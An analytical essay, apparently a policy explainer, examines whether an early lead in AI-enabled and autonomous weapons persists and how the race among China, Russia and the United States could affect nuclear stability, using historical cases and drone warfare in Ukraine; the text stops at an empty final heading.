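# First-mover advantage in AI-enabled weapons: why states find autonomy hard to give up, and what this does to nuclear stability

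## The argument and the terms it uses

AI-enabled weapons are weapons, or systems that direct weapons, whose performance depends on machine learning. Machine-learning software picks up patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Armed forces use it to sort intelligence, recognise targets and steer drones that have lost contact with their pilots. Some weapons are also autonomous, which means that once someone activates them, they select and attack targets without further human action. China, Russia and the United States, which have the three largest nuclear arsenals, are pursuing both AI-enabled and autonomous weapons.

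In the late 2010s, strategists began to study seriously how AI-enabled weapons might affect the risk of nuclear war. James Johnson's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare* (2020) argued that the competition to acquire these weapons is itself dangerous. In his account, each of the three powers hopes to gain or keep a lead by fielding military AI before the others, so each will find it hard to hold back, and their rivalry could upset the balance that has kept nuclear-armed states from attacking one another. Several terms in this argument sound alike but mean quite different things.

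### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The usual starting point is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which is due for an update under a presidential memorandum of June 2026. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets" after activation with no more input from a human operator, where "engage" means attack. The classification depends on who picks the target. A weapon that picks its own targets and can attack without waiting for approval is autonomous even if a supervisor can call it off. A weapon is semi-autonomous if a person has already chosen the target or a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation of tanks. An instruction to attack any tank of a given model is too broad to qualify.

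That definition doesn't mention AI. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars without an operator since the early 1990s, well before today's machine learning. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article on the American law and policy site Just Security, describes the Harpy as arguably autonomous. By contrast, the Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting software, depends on AI to combine intelligence into a single picture, but people decide what to strike. Whether some other weapons count as autonomous depends on how their owners use them. The Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril, can by some accounts carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack.

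Much of what worries Johnson is AI that advises rather than attacks, such as early-warning systems, intelligence analysis and software that recommends decisions. He also discusses cyberattack at length, and Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyber capabilities. A ban on autonomous weapons, as the Pentagon defines them, would therefore leave many of his concerns unaddressed.

Governments have not agreed on this or any other definition for use in international forums, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of the US Congress. Some participants in the debate call for "meaningful human control" over weapons. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", and told the United Nations in 2016 that it had kept the phrase vague on purpose because the right level depends on the setting. The disagreement affects questions of fact,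 such as whether autonomous weapons have already been used. After a UN report in 2021 described the use of a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, against retreating forces in Libya, some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, but its manufacturer disputed this. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, states in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. It also proposes widening the definition to cover targeting software, on the ground that software like Maven will soon select and engage targets without an operator. Any count of who has autonomous weapons, and how many, therefore depends on the definition used.

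### First to field and first to strike

A first-mover advantage is what a state gains by fielding a capability before its rivals do. It builds up over years of peace. A CSIS paper argues that inventing the atomic bomb gave the United States a strategic lead that lasted about a generation, and that the first country to build software that can run a whole force of unmanned systems will hold a comparable advantage.

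A first-strike advantage is what a state gains by attacking first in a crisis, when hours or minutes count. Johnson's example is a war between the United States and China. American commanders would have a strong incentive to destroy China's mobile missiles and their command networks before China could use them. Those networks probably carry orders for both conventional and nuclear forces, so Chinese leaders might interpret the attack as an attempt to disarm them or as the prelude to a nuclear strike.

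People often confuse being the first to own a weapon with being the first to use it, and Johnson's wording is not always clear. In a passage on cyberattack, he writes that better AI would favour "first movers", which could mean either.

A state can gain an advantage from adopting AI first without gaining one from striking first. If it is the first to use AI to hide its own missiles, it makes a first strike against it less tempting. If it is the first to use AI to find an enemy's hidden missiles, it gains both advantages. Whether a race for military AI makes states keener to strike first therefore depends on which uses prevail, and on whether rivals can tell protective uses from threatening ones. Johnson doubts that they can, arguing that when one state uses AI to protect its own nuclear forces, the other could easily perceive a threat to its forces.

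### Second strikes and stability

The value of a first strike depends on what the victim would have left. Second-strike capability means nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. A state that is sure of this capability can wait when its sensors detect what appear to be incoming missiles, because it can still retaliate if the warning is real. A state that is unsure has minutes to choose between firing its weapons and perhaps losing them. Thomas Schelling, an economist whose books shaped deterrence theory, wrote that when speed is critical the victim of a false alarm "is under terrible pressure". Johnson quotes the line and adds that AI will shorten the time further. He expects the states least confident in their second-strike capability to be the most inclined to automate retaliation, and names China, North Korea, Pakistan and perhaps Russia.

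Strategic stability, which the AI contest is supposed to upset, has no single accepted definition. Johnson defines it narrowly, as a situation in which no country has an incentive to launch a nuclear first strike. Strategists commonly add a second condition, that no country feels pressed to race for more or better arms. The two conditions can conflict, because a state that builds more missiles may make its retaliation surer, and so calm a future crisis, while giving its rivals a reason to build more as well. Under the broader definition, a race for military AI is itself a loss of stability, even if it never makes a first strike attractive. Because Johnson uses the narrow one, he has to show how the race would lead someone to strike first.

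### The nuclear setting in 2026

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimated that they had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, and 2,100 to 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Russia, with a stockpile of about 4,400, and the United States together hold some 83 per cent of the usable warheads. China has around 620, up from 600 a year before, and its arsenal is growing faster than any other. Even 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would amount to about a quarter of either the Russian or the American stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened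 escalation risks* (2026). China may also have begun to keep a few warheads on missiles in peacetime, which Kristensen and Korda interpret as a way to strengthen its second strike. SIPRI reports that advocates of nuclear weapons in the United States treat China's deployments as a reason to deploy more. New START, which limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026, and no treaty now limits any of these arsenals. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* records that Russia offered to keep to the limits if the United States did. President Trump declined, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial from the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for arms control. On 19 November 2026 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised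 a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but negotiations on a new treaty have not begun.

### Johnson's argument as a chain of claims

*In the AI age, the world must work together* (Johnson, 2021) summarises Johnson's article in four themes. The first is that AI does little to nuclear stability by itself but amplifies the effects of other technologies. Missile defences, cyber tools and conventional weapons able to destroy nuclear forces already exist, and AI makes them faster and leaves people less time to decide. Patriot missile batteries, for instance, can already track and attack incoming targets without human intervention, and AI would let their successors monitor and improve their own performance too. Johnson therefore only has to show that AI makes existing dangers appreciably worse, not that a machine will ever hold authority to launch nuclear weapons. As far as outsiders can tell,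 machines do not hold that authority now. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI in nuclear command mostly supports maintenance, training and routine monitoring.

His second theme is that perceptions of AI matter at least as much as its performance. If a nuclear power's leaders believe a drone swarm could disarm them, they will act on that belief even if it is wrong. Johnson's main example is weak. In 2016 China seized an American underwater drone, calling it a hazard to shipping, and the United States called the seizure unlawful. China returned the drone after a few days of diplomacy, so the episode is evidence of confusion over the rules for new machines, but hardly of escalation. A Cold War case in the 2020 article fits better. The Soviet Union built a computer program, VRYAN, to warn of an American nuclear attack, but fed it biased data, and Soviet fears grew as a result. VRYAN was far less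 advanced than modern AI, but the problems were the data and how officials interpreted the output, and a better program would not necessarily have fixed either.

Third, several great powers are pursuing AI at once, in a world of nine nuclear states with different interests and different tolerance for risk. Some may skimp on testing to get ahead. Johnson thinks the greatest present risk is that a state will bring unsafe and unverified AI into decisions about nuclear use. He also worries about speed. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms helped wipe a trillion dollars off American share prices within minutes, and Johnson fears something similar in cyberspace, missile defence or anti-satellite warfare, where rivals compete under few rules. No authority above states can impose common fail-safes, as one can in financial markets.

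The last theme connects the others to the technological race between states. The perceived benefits of AI-enabled and autonomous weapons "may prove irresistible" because states want to keep the technological lead or, in the case of China and perhaps Russia, to take it.

Johnson also considers how AI might be stabilizing. It might correct for human failings in a crisis, such as groupthink or the urge to persist with a failing plan. Uncertainty about what an enemy's machines will do might make leaders more careful. Better intelligence might reassure both sides, but he argues that they would need equal access to it, shared trust in the systems that produce it, and peaceful intentions. He thinks this is unlikely among states that want to change the existing order. That judgement is more about politics than technology, and readers who expect more caution from nuclear powers will find the whole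 argument less alarming.

As a chain of claims, the argument runs roughly from the last theme back to the first.

| Claim | Section that tests it |
|---|---|
| 1. A state that fields military AI early gains a lead worth having. | How long an early lead in military AI lasts |
| 2. Autonomy makes weapons more effective, above all by making them faster. | What autonomy adds to a weapon in combat |
| 3. China, Russia and the United States are all seeking the lead. | How China, Russia and the United States pursue the lead |
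| 4. None of them can safely hold back alone. | Why each state arms even when all would gain from restraint |
| 5. No agreement holds them back together. | What negotiations on autonomous weapons have achieved |
| 6. AI makes nuclear forces easier to destroy, or leads their owners to think so. | Whether AI can expose nuclear forces to a first strike |
| 7. States that doubt their second strike hand more of warning and launch to machines. | How fear of a first strike leads to automated warning and launch |
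| 8. Fighting at machine speed escapes human control and turns nuclear. | How fast conventional fighting could turn nuclear |
| 9. A state that is falling behind prefers war now to weakness later. | When a rival's growing lead makes war look attractive |

The claims about the race depend on one another. If an early lead is worth little, or autonomy adds little in combat, states have less reason to race, although leaders who wrongly think a lead is valuable will race anyway. The other four claims are more independent, because each describes a separate route to nuclear war, and any one of those routes would be enough to make the race dangerous. Johnson hardly develops the route through preventive war. He lists shifts of power between great states among the forces that erode stability, and quotes the political scientist John Mearsheimer on the temptation to change an unacceptable status quo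 by force, but he does not explain when a rival's lead in AI would make a state fight.

He also says little about the value of the lead, on which the rest of the race depends. Neither the article nor the summary estimates how large an advantage the first state to field military AI would have, or how soon others could catch up.

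## How long an early lead in military AI lasts

A state that is first to invent a weapon gains little until its forces have enough of these weapons to matter. The advantage ends when a rival fields something comparable or finds a way to defeat the weapon. Delays in the state's own armed forces therefore shorten its lead, just as fast progress by rivals does.

Suppose country A has a working prototype of an AI-enabled weapon 18 months before country B. A needs 36 months to turn the prototype into a fielded force, because it has to test the weapon, buy it, train crews and rewrite its tactics. B needs 24. Counting from A's prototype, A's force is ready in month 36 and B's in month 42 (18 + 24), so A is the only one with a fielded force for six months. The usable lead is A's head start plus B's fielding time, minus A's fielding time.

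The figures are invented, but modest changes to them can triple the lead or hand it to B. All times below are in months.

| Change to the example | A's head start | B's fielding time | A's fielding time | A's usable lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 24 | 36 | 6 |
| A fields the weapon as fast as B | 18 | 24 | 24 | 18 |
| Testing costs A another six months | 18 | 24 | 42 | 0 |
| Testing costs A another year | 18 | 24 | 48 | −6 |
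| B steals the design and saves a year | 6 | 24 | 36 | −6 |
| B lacks key skills and needs seven years | 18 | 84 | 36 | 66 |

A negative number means that B fields the weapon first, despite inventing it later. A countermeasure can also shorten the lead. If B learned to jam the weapon three months after first facing it, A would get only three months of effective use, even in the last row, where B's own version is more than five years away.

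### Money and organisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the American political scientist Michael Horowitz explained why fielding times differ. His adoption-capacity theory holds that an innovation's spread depends on how much it costs to adopt and how much an armed force has to change to use it. The cost depends on the price of each unit and whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military. The organisational change is greater if the innovation alters what a force regards as its main job or threatens the officers who run it, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Expensive equipment that fits existing habits favours rich, established powers. An innovation that requires major reorganisation can put the leading power at a disadvantage, because that power has the most invested in the old way of fighting.

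In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) applied the theory to AI and concluded that how long an early lead lasts depends heavily on where the useful software comes from. If military AI closely resembles commercial AI, it will spread quickly, as railways did in the nineteenth century. Companies built railways to carry freight, so no army could keep the advantage to itself for long. Military software with no obvious civilian counterpart, such as a program that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed, would be harder for rivals to copy, and an early adopter could keep a substantial advantage. The computing power needed to train an advanced model could also slow its spread, although running the model afterwards takes far less. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expects AI's general-purpose character to limit first-mover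 advantages in most uses.

The organisational hurdle varies just as much. The US military easily accepted software that sorts drone video because it left the hierarchy alone, whereas replacing crewed aircraft with swarms of cheap drones would change it. Horowitz's example is the X-47B, an experimental American drone that could take off from an aircraft carrier and land on one autonomously. The United States had this prototype years early, and the Navy could have developed it into a stealthy armed aircraft, but it chose instead to buy an unmanned tanker, the MQ-25, to refuel its crewed jets. Horowitz blames bureaucratic resistance, though a navy short of tankers might have made the same choice for other reasons.

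### Why some weapons are hard to copy

Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that military technology has become much harder to copy over the past 150 years because it has become more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Its software grew from 1,000 lines in the F-4 Phantom (1958) to 5.6 million in the F-35 (2015). Each added part can interfere with the others, and engineers learn to prevent this through years of trial and error, much of which they never write down. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a defector could reveal only a fraction of what they collectively know. Even the country that invented a technology can lose this kind of knowledge. When the United States needed more of a material used in its nuclear warheads, it had few records and almost none of the original staff,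 so making the material again took ten years and over $90 million.

The Gillis compare China's rise with that of Imperial Germany, which copied Britain's best battleship in three to five years. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s with far more money, an open world economy and a great deal of stolen data, but two decades later its aircraft was still inferior to the American F-22. The Diplomat's *Is China’s Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property* (2019) points out that this implies first-mover advantages in military technology may be growing. That assessment of China is now seven years old, however. China has since put its J-20 stealth fighter into mass production, and even a somewhat inferior copy can matter in large enough numbers.

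Robert Farley, another scholar of military technology, questioned the comparison, arguing that the British battleship was mostly a rearrangement of existing technologies, which made it easier to copy than stealth. The Gillis replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that the ship's components were also new or still in development, and that the F-22 built on earlier stealth aircraft too. Their answer is fair, but two cases a century apart aren't enough to separate the effect of complexity from that of everything else that changed in between. Their case is strongest for very advanced systems that draw on a broad industrial base, as *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) allows. That includes a fighter jet flown by AI, but not a cheap drone with image-recognition software.

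Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the benefits of a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, go to the country that spreads it most widely through its economy, whoever invented it. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy because, Ding argues, it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who carried new methods of making machines from one industry to the next over several decades. The military equivalent would be an armed force that uses AI in its repair depots, supply chains and staff offices as well as in a few showpiece weapons. Ding's main evidence concerns economic growth, so it supports Horowitz's emphasis on adoption only indirectly.

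### Battleships and aircraft carriers

The Royal Navy commissioned HMS Dreadnought on 2 December 1906, fourteen months after laying its keel. It carried ten 12-inch guns, had the firepower of two or three earlier battleships, and used steam turbines to reach 21 knots. Germany had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903, but its shipyards kept developing obsolete designs until late 1905. Its first ship of the new type, the Nassau, entered service on 1 October 1909, 34 months after Dreadnought. The Nassau still had piston engines, and Germany's first turbine-driven battleships arrived only in 1912. Britain's lead therefore lasted just under three years if it ended with the Nassau, and more than five if it ended with the turbine-driven ships. It was gone by the Battle of Jutland in 1916, where 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German ones hit their targets, according to the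 Gillises' figures.

Britain nevertheless stayed well ahead at sea. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, counts 45 British dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service or under construction when war broke out in 1914, against 26 German ones. Britain had outbuilt its imitator and raised taxes to pay for it. The dreadnought may even have weakened Britain's position at first. Sandhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, argues that the new ship, which made all previous designs obsolete, wiped out Britain's existing advantage and gave Germany an opening. The British case fits the financial half of Horowitz's theory. The organisational half hardly applied, since a dreadnought was still a battleship and the same admirals could command it. Bönker adds that clear-headed observers in both countries saw early on that Germany had lost the race,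 but German naval leaders would not admit it before 1914, so a race can evidently continue after one side has no realistic hope of winning.

Aircraft carriers are a better test of the organisational half. The Royal Navy invented them in 1918, but other navies got the main benefit. Britain had the world's best battleship fleet and, as Horowitz recounts, at first valued carriers mainly as bases for aircraft that would spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and came to use carriers as mobile airfields that could strike on their own. In December 1941, 23 years after the British invention, six Japanese carriers attacked Pearl Harbor with some 350 aircraft.

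Countries that adopted aircraft carriers later found them very hard to master. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that China, after twenty years of work, was only starting to become competent at carrier operations. The hard part is launching and recovering aircraft and coordinating them with the rest of a fleet, which crews learn through practice. If fighting with large numbers of AI-enabled weapons turns out to demand similar skill, the first force to learn it could keep an advantage long after its software has become widely available.

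### Copying and countering drones in Ukraine

Small drones can be built in hours, largely from commercial parts, whereas battleships and carriers took years. Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*, records Mauro Gilli's view that the debate on drone warfare had almost completely faded away. Gilli thought drones were vulnerable to basic countermeasures, hard to make reliable, and dependent on communications that most countries lacked. The war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed that he had underestimated drones, which both armies now use in enormous numbers. But he was right that they are vulnerable to countermeasures, which appear quickly.

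Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told the US Congress in March 2024 how quickly Russia had countered Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell that the United States supplied to Ukraine. The shell hit its targets about 70 per cent of the time at first, but six weeks later the rate was 6 per cent because Russia had adapted its jamming. Excalibur doesn't depend on AI, but jamming also disrupts drones that need a radio link or satellite navigation.

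Copying a new weapon takes longer than countering it. In the spring of 2024 Russia began to use drones steered through a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect, and that August it used them in larger numbers in its Kursk region. Ukrainian units had large numbers of their own by early 2025. The delay was six months to a year, depending on the dates chosen, even though optical fibre was already an ordinary commercial product.

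These cases suggest that a lead lasts weeks before an enemy finds a counter and months before it has a copy. Germany needed 34 months to answer Dreadnought. Part of the difference comes from wartime conditions, since an army at war gets results from the front every day and will accept crude equipment that a peacetime ministry would reject. The speed of copying a small drone is also a poor guide to how fast anyone could copy a submarine. For cheap weapons, though, an advantage seems to consist of a series of short leads, and a state that can produce a new version every few months may stay ahead. AI could speed up that cycle. Software can counter jamming by steering a drone to its target after the link is cut, and an army can send an update to thousands of drones without building new ones. Production matters too, and *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) takes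 the war as evidence that quantity has regained importance after decades in which precision seemed to count for more.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

The most capable AI models still come from American companies. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single score, calculated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, a newsletter article, puts China's top models "only months behind" and calls the American lead fragile.

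Seven months is a short lead by the standards of military procurement. If the United States took eight months longer than China to turn an equally good model into a fielded system, China would field it first. It is just as possible that slow adoption by China's military could widen the gap to several years.

The gap in models is a poor guide to the gap in weapons for other reasons too. A drone has to recognise a vehicle using a small onboard chip, often through smoke or camouflage, and a model that excels at mathematics may be far too large to fit. Military software also has to withstand enemies who try to hack it or feed it false signals, which Horowitz thinks could make even image recognition harder to transfer from civilian use. And a better model cannot make up for missing sensors, missiles or trained crews. A better model probably helps most with work that resembles office work, such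 as intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations, where an armed force can adopt it with little new hardware.

### How a lead leaks

Espionage can help a rival catch up sooner, but the Gillis think people exaggerate its value for complex hardware. Stolen designs may be out of date or omit how the parts fit together. In one of their examples, the Soviet Union learned from an American spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. The Soviet Union solved this problem in the early 1980s by buying suitable machines from a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, in breach of Western export controls.

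A trained AI model is easier to steal than a propeller because its abilities reside in its weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief who obtains them can run the model on suitable chips without knowing how it was trained. The thief still has to connect it to sensors and weapons, where the Gillis' argument about integration applies again. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so nobody needs to steal them. Mishra and colleagues report that researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. They add that open models help armed groups, and that smaller states can license models they could not afford to train.

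The ability to build leading AI models spreads more slowly. Training one requires very large numbers of advanced chips, and export controls on these chips raise the cost for anyone the United States wants to exclude. States can therefore catch up in using AI well before they catch up in making it. AI may also make complex military hardware easier to copy, by making up for some of the experience an imitator lacks. Andrea and Mauro Gilli judged in 2019 that machine learning could only complement human creativity and intuition in design, but AI has advanced a great deal since then.

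### Whether a lead could grow

Some AI researchers and executives expect the leader in AI to keep widening its lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine. On this view, once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, human researchers no longer limit progress, and the pace depends on how good the best available AI is at research. The leader has the best AI, so it improves fastest, and its advantage compounds. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". *The Great AI Game*, from the Vienna research institute oiip, calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China.

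The argument is easier to judge if one separates the gap in ability from the gap in time. Suppose a follower repeats everything the leader does, six months later. If ability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If AI research speeds up until ability doubles every three months, the leader is four times as capable, although the follower still reaches each level six months late. For the advantage to become permanent, the leader must either build something decisive within those six months or stop the follower from continuing. Some proponents expect the leader to halt rival programmes by threat or force, and that prospect might lead a rival to attack first.

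Six months is also very little time to field a weapon. In the example of countries A and B, country A needed 36 months. A short lead in models would be decisive only if AI also sped up testing, manufacturing and training, or if it produced a weapon that needed little of them, as a cyberattack might. Proponents reply that AI will automate industry as well. That may happen, but it is a separate prediction from the one about research, and for most kinds of weapon the doctrine requires both to be true.

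The prediction about research looks much stronger than it did a few years ago. Amadori and colleagues cite measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, showing that the software tasks models could complete by themselves went from those that take a person 30 seconds in March 2023 to those that take 15 minutes in February 2025. Leading models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. Segal argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that the geopolitical effect depends on whether models keep improving predictably as developers add data and computing power.

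There is less evidence that anyone is pulling away from their competitors. Anthropic, a leading American AI company, once told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. At the end of 2026, several companies still have models of similar strength, and China's best models are still some months behind. This doesn't refute the doctrine, because its supporters can say that research is not yet automated enough. The strongest evidence for it would be a growing time lag between American and Chinese models, which would mean that followers could no longer repeat the leader's steps as quickly as the leader took them.

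Horowitz doubted in 2018 that any country would get far enough ahead to consolidate its position before others caught up, even with an AI of general human ability. But he still expected states to race, whether military AI spread slowly or quickly. If it spread slowly, they would fear falling too far behind to catch up, and if it spread quickly, they would have to develop it quickly just to keep up. Progress in software is also much harder to observe than the construction of a warship, so he thought governments would assume the worst about their rivals.

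## What autonomy adds to a weapon in combat

Most small attack drones have a pilot, who flies the drone by radio while watching video from its camera. The pilot finds a target, decides whether to attack it and steers the drone into it. Software can take over one of these tasks and leave the others to the pilot. In Ukraine, the task it has taken over is usually steering.

Armed forces hand tasks to machines mainly because enemies jam radio links, some attacks come too fast for people to react, drones outnumber trained pilots, and commanders want to keep soldiers out of danger. Johnson stresses speed, but in Ukraine jamming has mattered more.

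### Jammed radio links

A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies a drone uses, blocking commands and video. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses the last 250 metres in nine seconds, and it will probably miss if it loses contact with its pilot at that point. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends.

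Ukrainian companies responded with terminal guidance, software that finishes the attack. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, describes it in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study based on dozens of interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target such as a truck and flips a switch. A red square appears around the truck on the screen, and the drone's computer takes control. One program follows the truck while another flies the drone. Local jammers then make little difference, because the drone can lock on from about a kilometre away. Moving targets are very hard to hit by hand because the radio link has a delay of two or three seconds, which the software avoids. Since a person chose the truck, the drone is semi-autonomous under the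 Pentagon's definition.

Pilots told CSIS that most missions by small, cheap drones have only a 10 to 15 per cent chance of success, and that even highly skilled pilots succeed only 30 to 50 per cent of the time. Autonomous guidance reportedly raises the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures come from interviews, some of them with companies that sell the equipment, and not from a trial in which similar pilots attacked similar targets with and without guidance. Pilots may save guided drones for easier targets, or not count those that crashed before locking on. "Success" is also a loose term, since a guided drone will probably hit a tank but not necessarily at its weakest point.

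Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. The numbers have since grown, and the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics has reportedly delivered more than 50,000 guidance modules to the front.

Drones can also beat jamming by using fibre-optic cables or radios that hop between frequencies. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that Russia's guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and the researchers it cites credit satellite-related upgrades. Each of these methods has drawbacks. Fibre adds weight and can snag or break, and satellite navigation can guide a bomb to a fixed point but can't follow a moving truck.

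### Drones and money per target

The hit rates make it possible to estimate what guidance is worth. If each drone has the same chance of hitting, the average number needed for one hit is 1 divided by that chance. At 15 per cent, that is 1 ÷ 0.15, or about 6.7 drones. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its guidance module costs $50 to $100. The table uses the higher figure and an assumed price of $500 for the drone itself.

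| Case | Chance of a hit | Drones per hit | Price per drone | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot, no guidance | 15% | 6.7 | $500 | $3,333 |
| Skilled pilot, no guidance | 40% | 2.5 | $500 | $1,250 |
| Guidance, at the reported rate | 75% | 1.3 | $600 | $800 |
| Guidance, if a third of drones never get close enough to lock on | 50% | 2.0 | $600 | $1,200 |

The module adds a fifth to the price of the drone, so it pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by a fifth, which for an ordinary pilot means from 15 to 18 per cent. Guidance would still be good value even if the reported gain were greatly exaggerated.

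The advantage over a skilled pilot is much less certain. In the last row, guidance saves only $50 per hit, and a hit does not always destroy the target. Suppose a skilled pilot aims for a tank's weak spots and two in three hits destroy it, while the guided drone hits anywhere on the tank and only one in three hits destroys it. Each tank destroyed then costs $1,875 with the skilled pilot and $2,400 with the guided drone, even if the drone hits at the reported rate of 75 per cent. Guidance is therefore most useful to an army with many inexperienced pilots, or in places where jamming would defeat even the best ones.

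### Attacks too fast for people

Warships had to defend against fast missiles long before modern AI. A radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at a height of 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away, because the curve of the earth hides it at longer distances. At 300 metres per second, the missile arrives in about 90 seconds. At 1,000 metres per second, it arrives in 28 seconds. In that time the crew must notice the missile, identify it, decide to fire and leave an interceptor enough time to reach it.

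If that fails, the ship has a last line of defence, such as the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980. When the missile is 1.5 kilometres away, the gun has between 1.5 and 5 seconds left, depending on the missile's speed. A person watching a screen and giving orders would be too slow, so the crew can switch the Phalanx to automatic and let it find, track and fire at missiles by itself. The crew in effect decides to fire in advance, when it switches the gun to automatic, though it can still turn the gun off. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons exempts defences like this from its extra senior review if they protect crewed ships or bases and people supervise them.

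Drones are bringing a milder form of the same problem to land warfare. On 28 August 2026 Russia attacked Ukraine with 96 strike drones, about 70 per cent of them jet-powered (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*). Jet drones fly faster than those with propellers, so defenders have less time to intercept them. Ukraine's success rate against jet drones reached 55 per cent in September (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*), though that figure doesn't separate the effect of autonomy from that of better radars or more interceptors. In 2025 The Fourth Law was still only planning sentry drones that would wait in front of a trench, spot an incoming small drone and launch themselves at it.

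### More drones than pilots

Kryzhanivska reported that in August 2026 Ukraine was sending more than 300 long-range drones a day into Russia, and that President Zelensky wanted 1,000. Software already does much of the flying on such missions. A route can have more than 1,000 turning points to avoid air defences, and the drone follows it by comparing what its camera sees with stored satellite images. But an operator of the Lyutyi, a drone that has played an important part in attacks on Russian oil refineries, told CSIS that each mission came with a plan of 15 to 20 pages and that the final approach was mainly manual. If each flight still needed this much human work, tripling the number of flights would require far more planners and operators.

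Terminal guidance saves labour because, at the hit rates in the table, a pilot needs about a fifth as many flights per hit. New operators can also learn the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, whereas flying a small attack drone by hand takes extensive practice. Someone still has to fly each small drone to the target area, so one pilot cannot fly several at once. Swarms, in which drones coordinate with each other and one person supervises many, would save more labour, but in 2025 Ukraine had only tried them in small experiments.

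The shortage extends to people who process intelligence. The founder of Griselda, a Ukrainian company whose software transcribes and sorts intercepted Russian calls, estimates that it removes 99 per cent of the human labour. The company may overstate its product's benefits, but even half that reduction would free many analysts. The software uses AI but does not involve an autonomous weapon.

### Sparing soldiers

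Russia has far more soldiers than Ukraine, so Ukrainian commanders have a strong reason to use machines for the most dangerous work. Ground robots completed more than 203,000 supply and evacuation missions at the front in 2026, according to Defence Ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukraine attacked Russian positions without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and drones that were all remotely controlled by people.

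A state can remove soldiers from the front without giving its weapons autonomy, but autonomy adds protection for the operators. Both armies hunt drone pilots, who usually have to stay within a few kilometres of the front and whose radio signals can reveal their position. A drone that flies its whole mission in radio silence gives the enemy no signal to trace. The Fourth Law is working towards such a drone. The pilot would only launch it and mark a point on a map, and the drone would fly there, drop its bomb and return.

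### Weapons that choose their own targets

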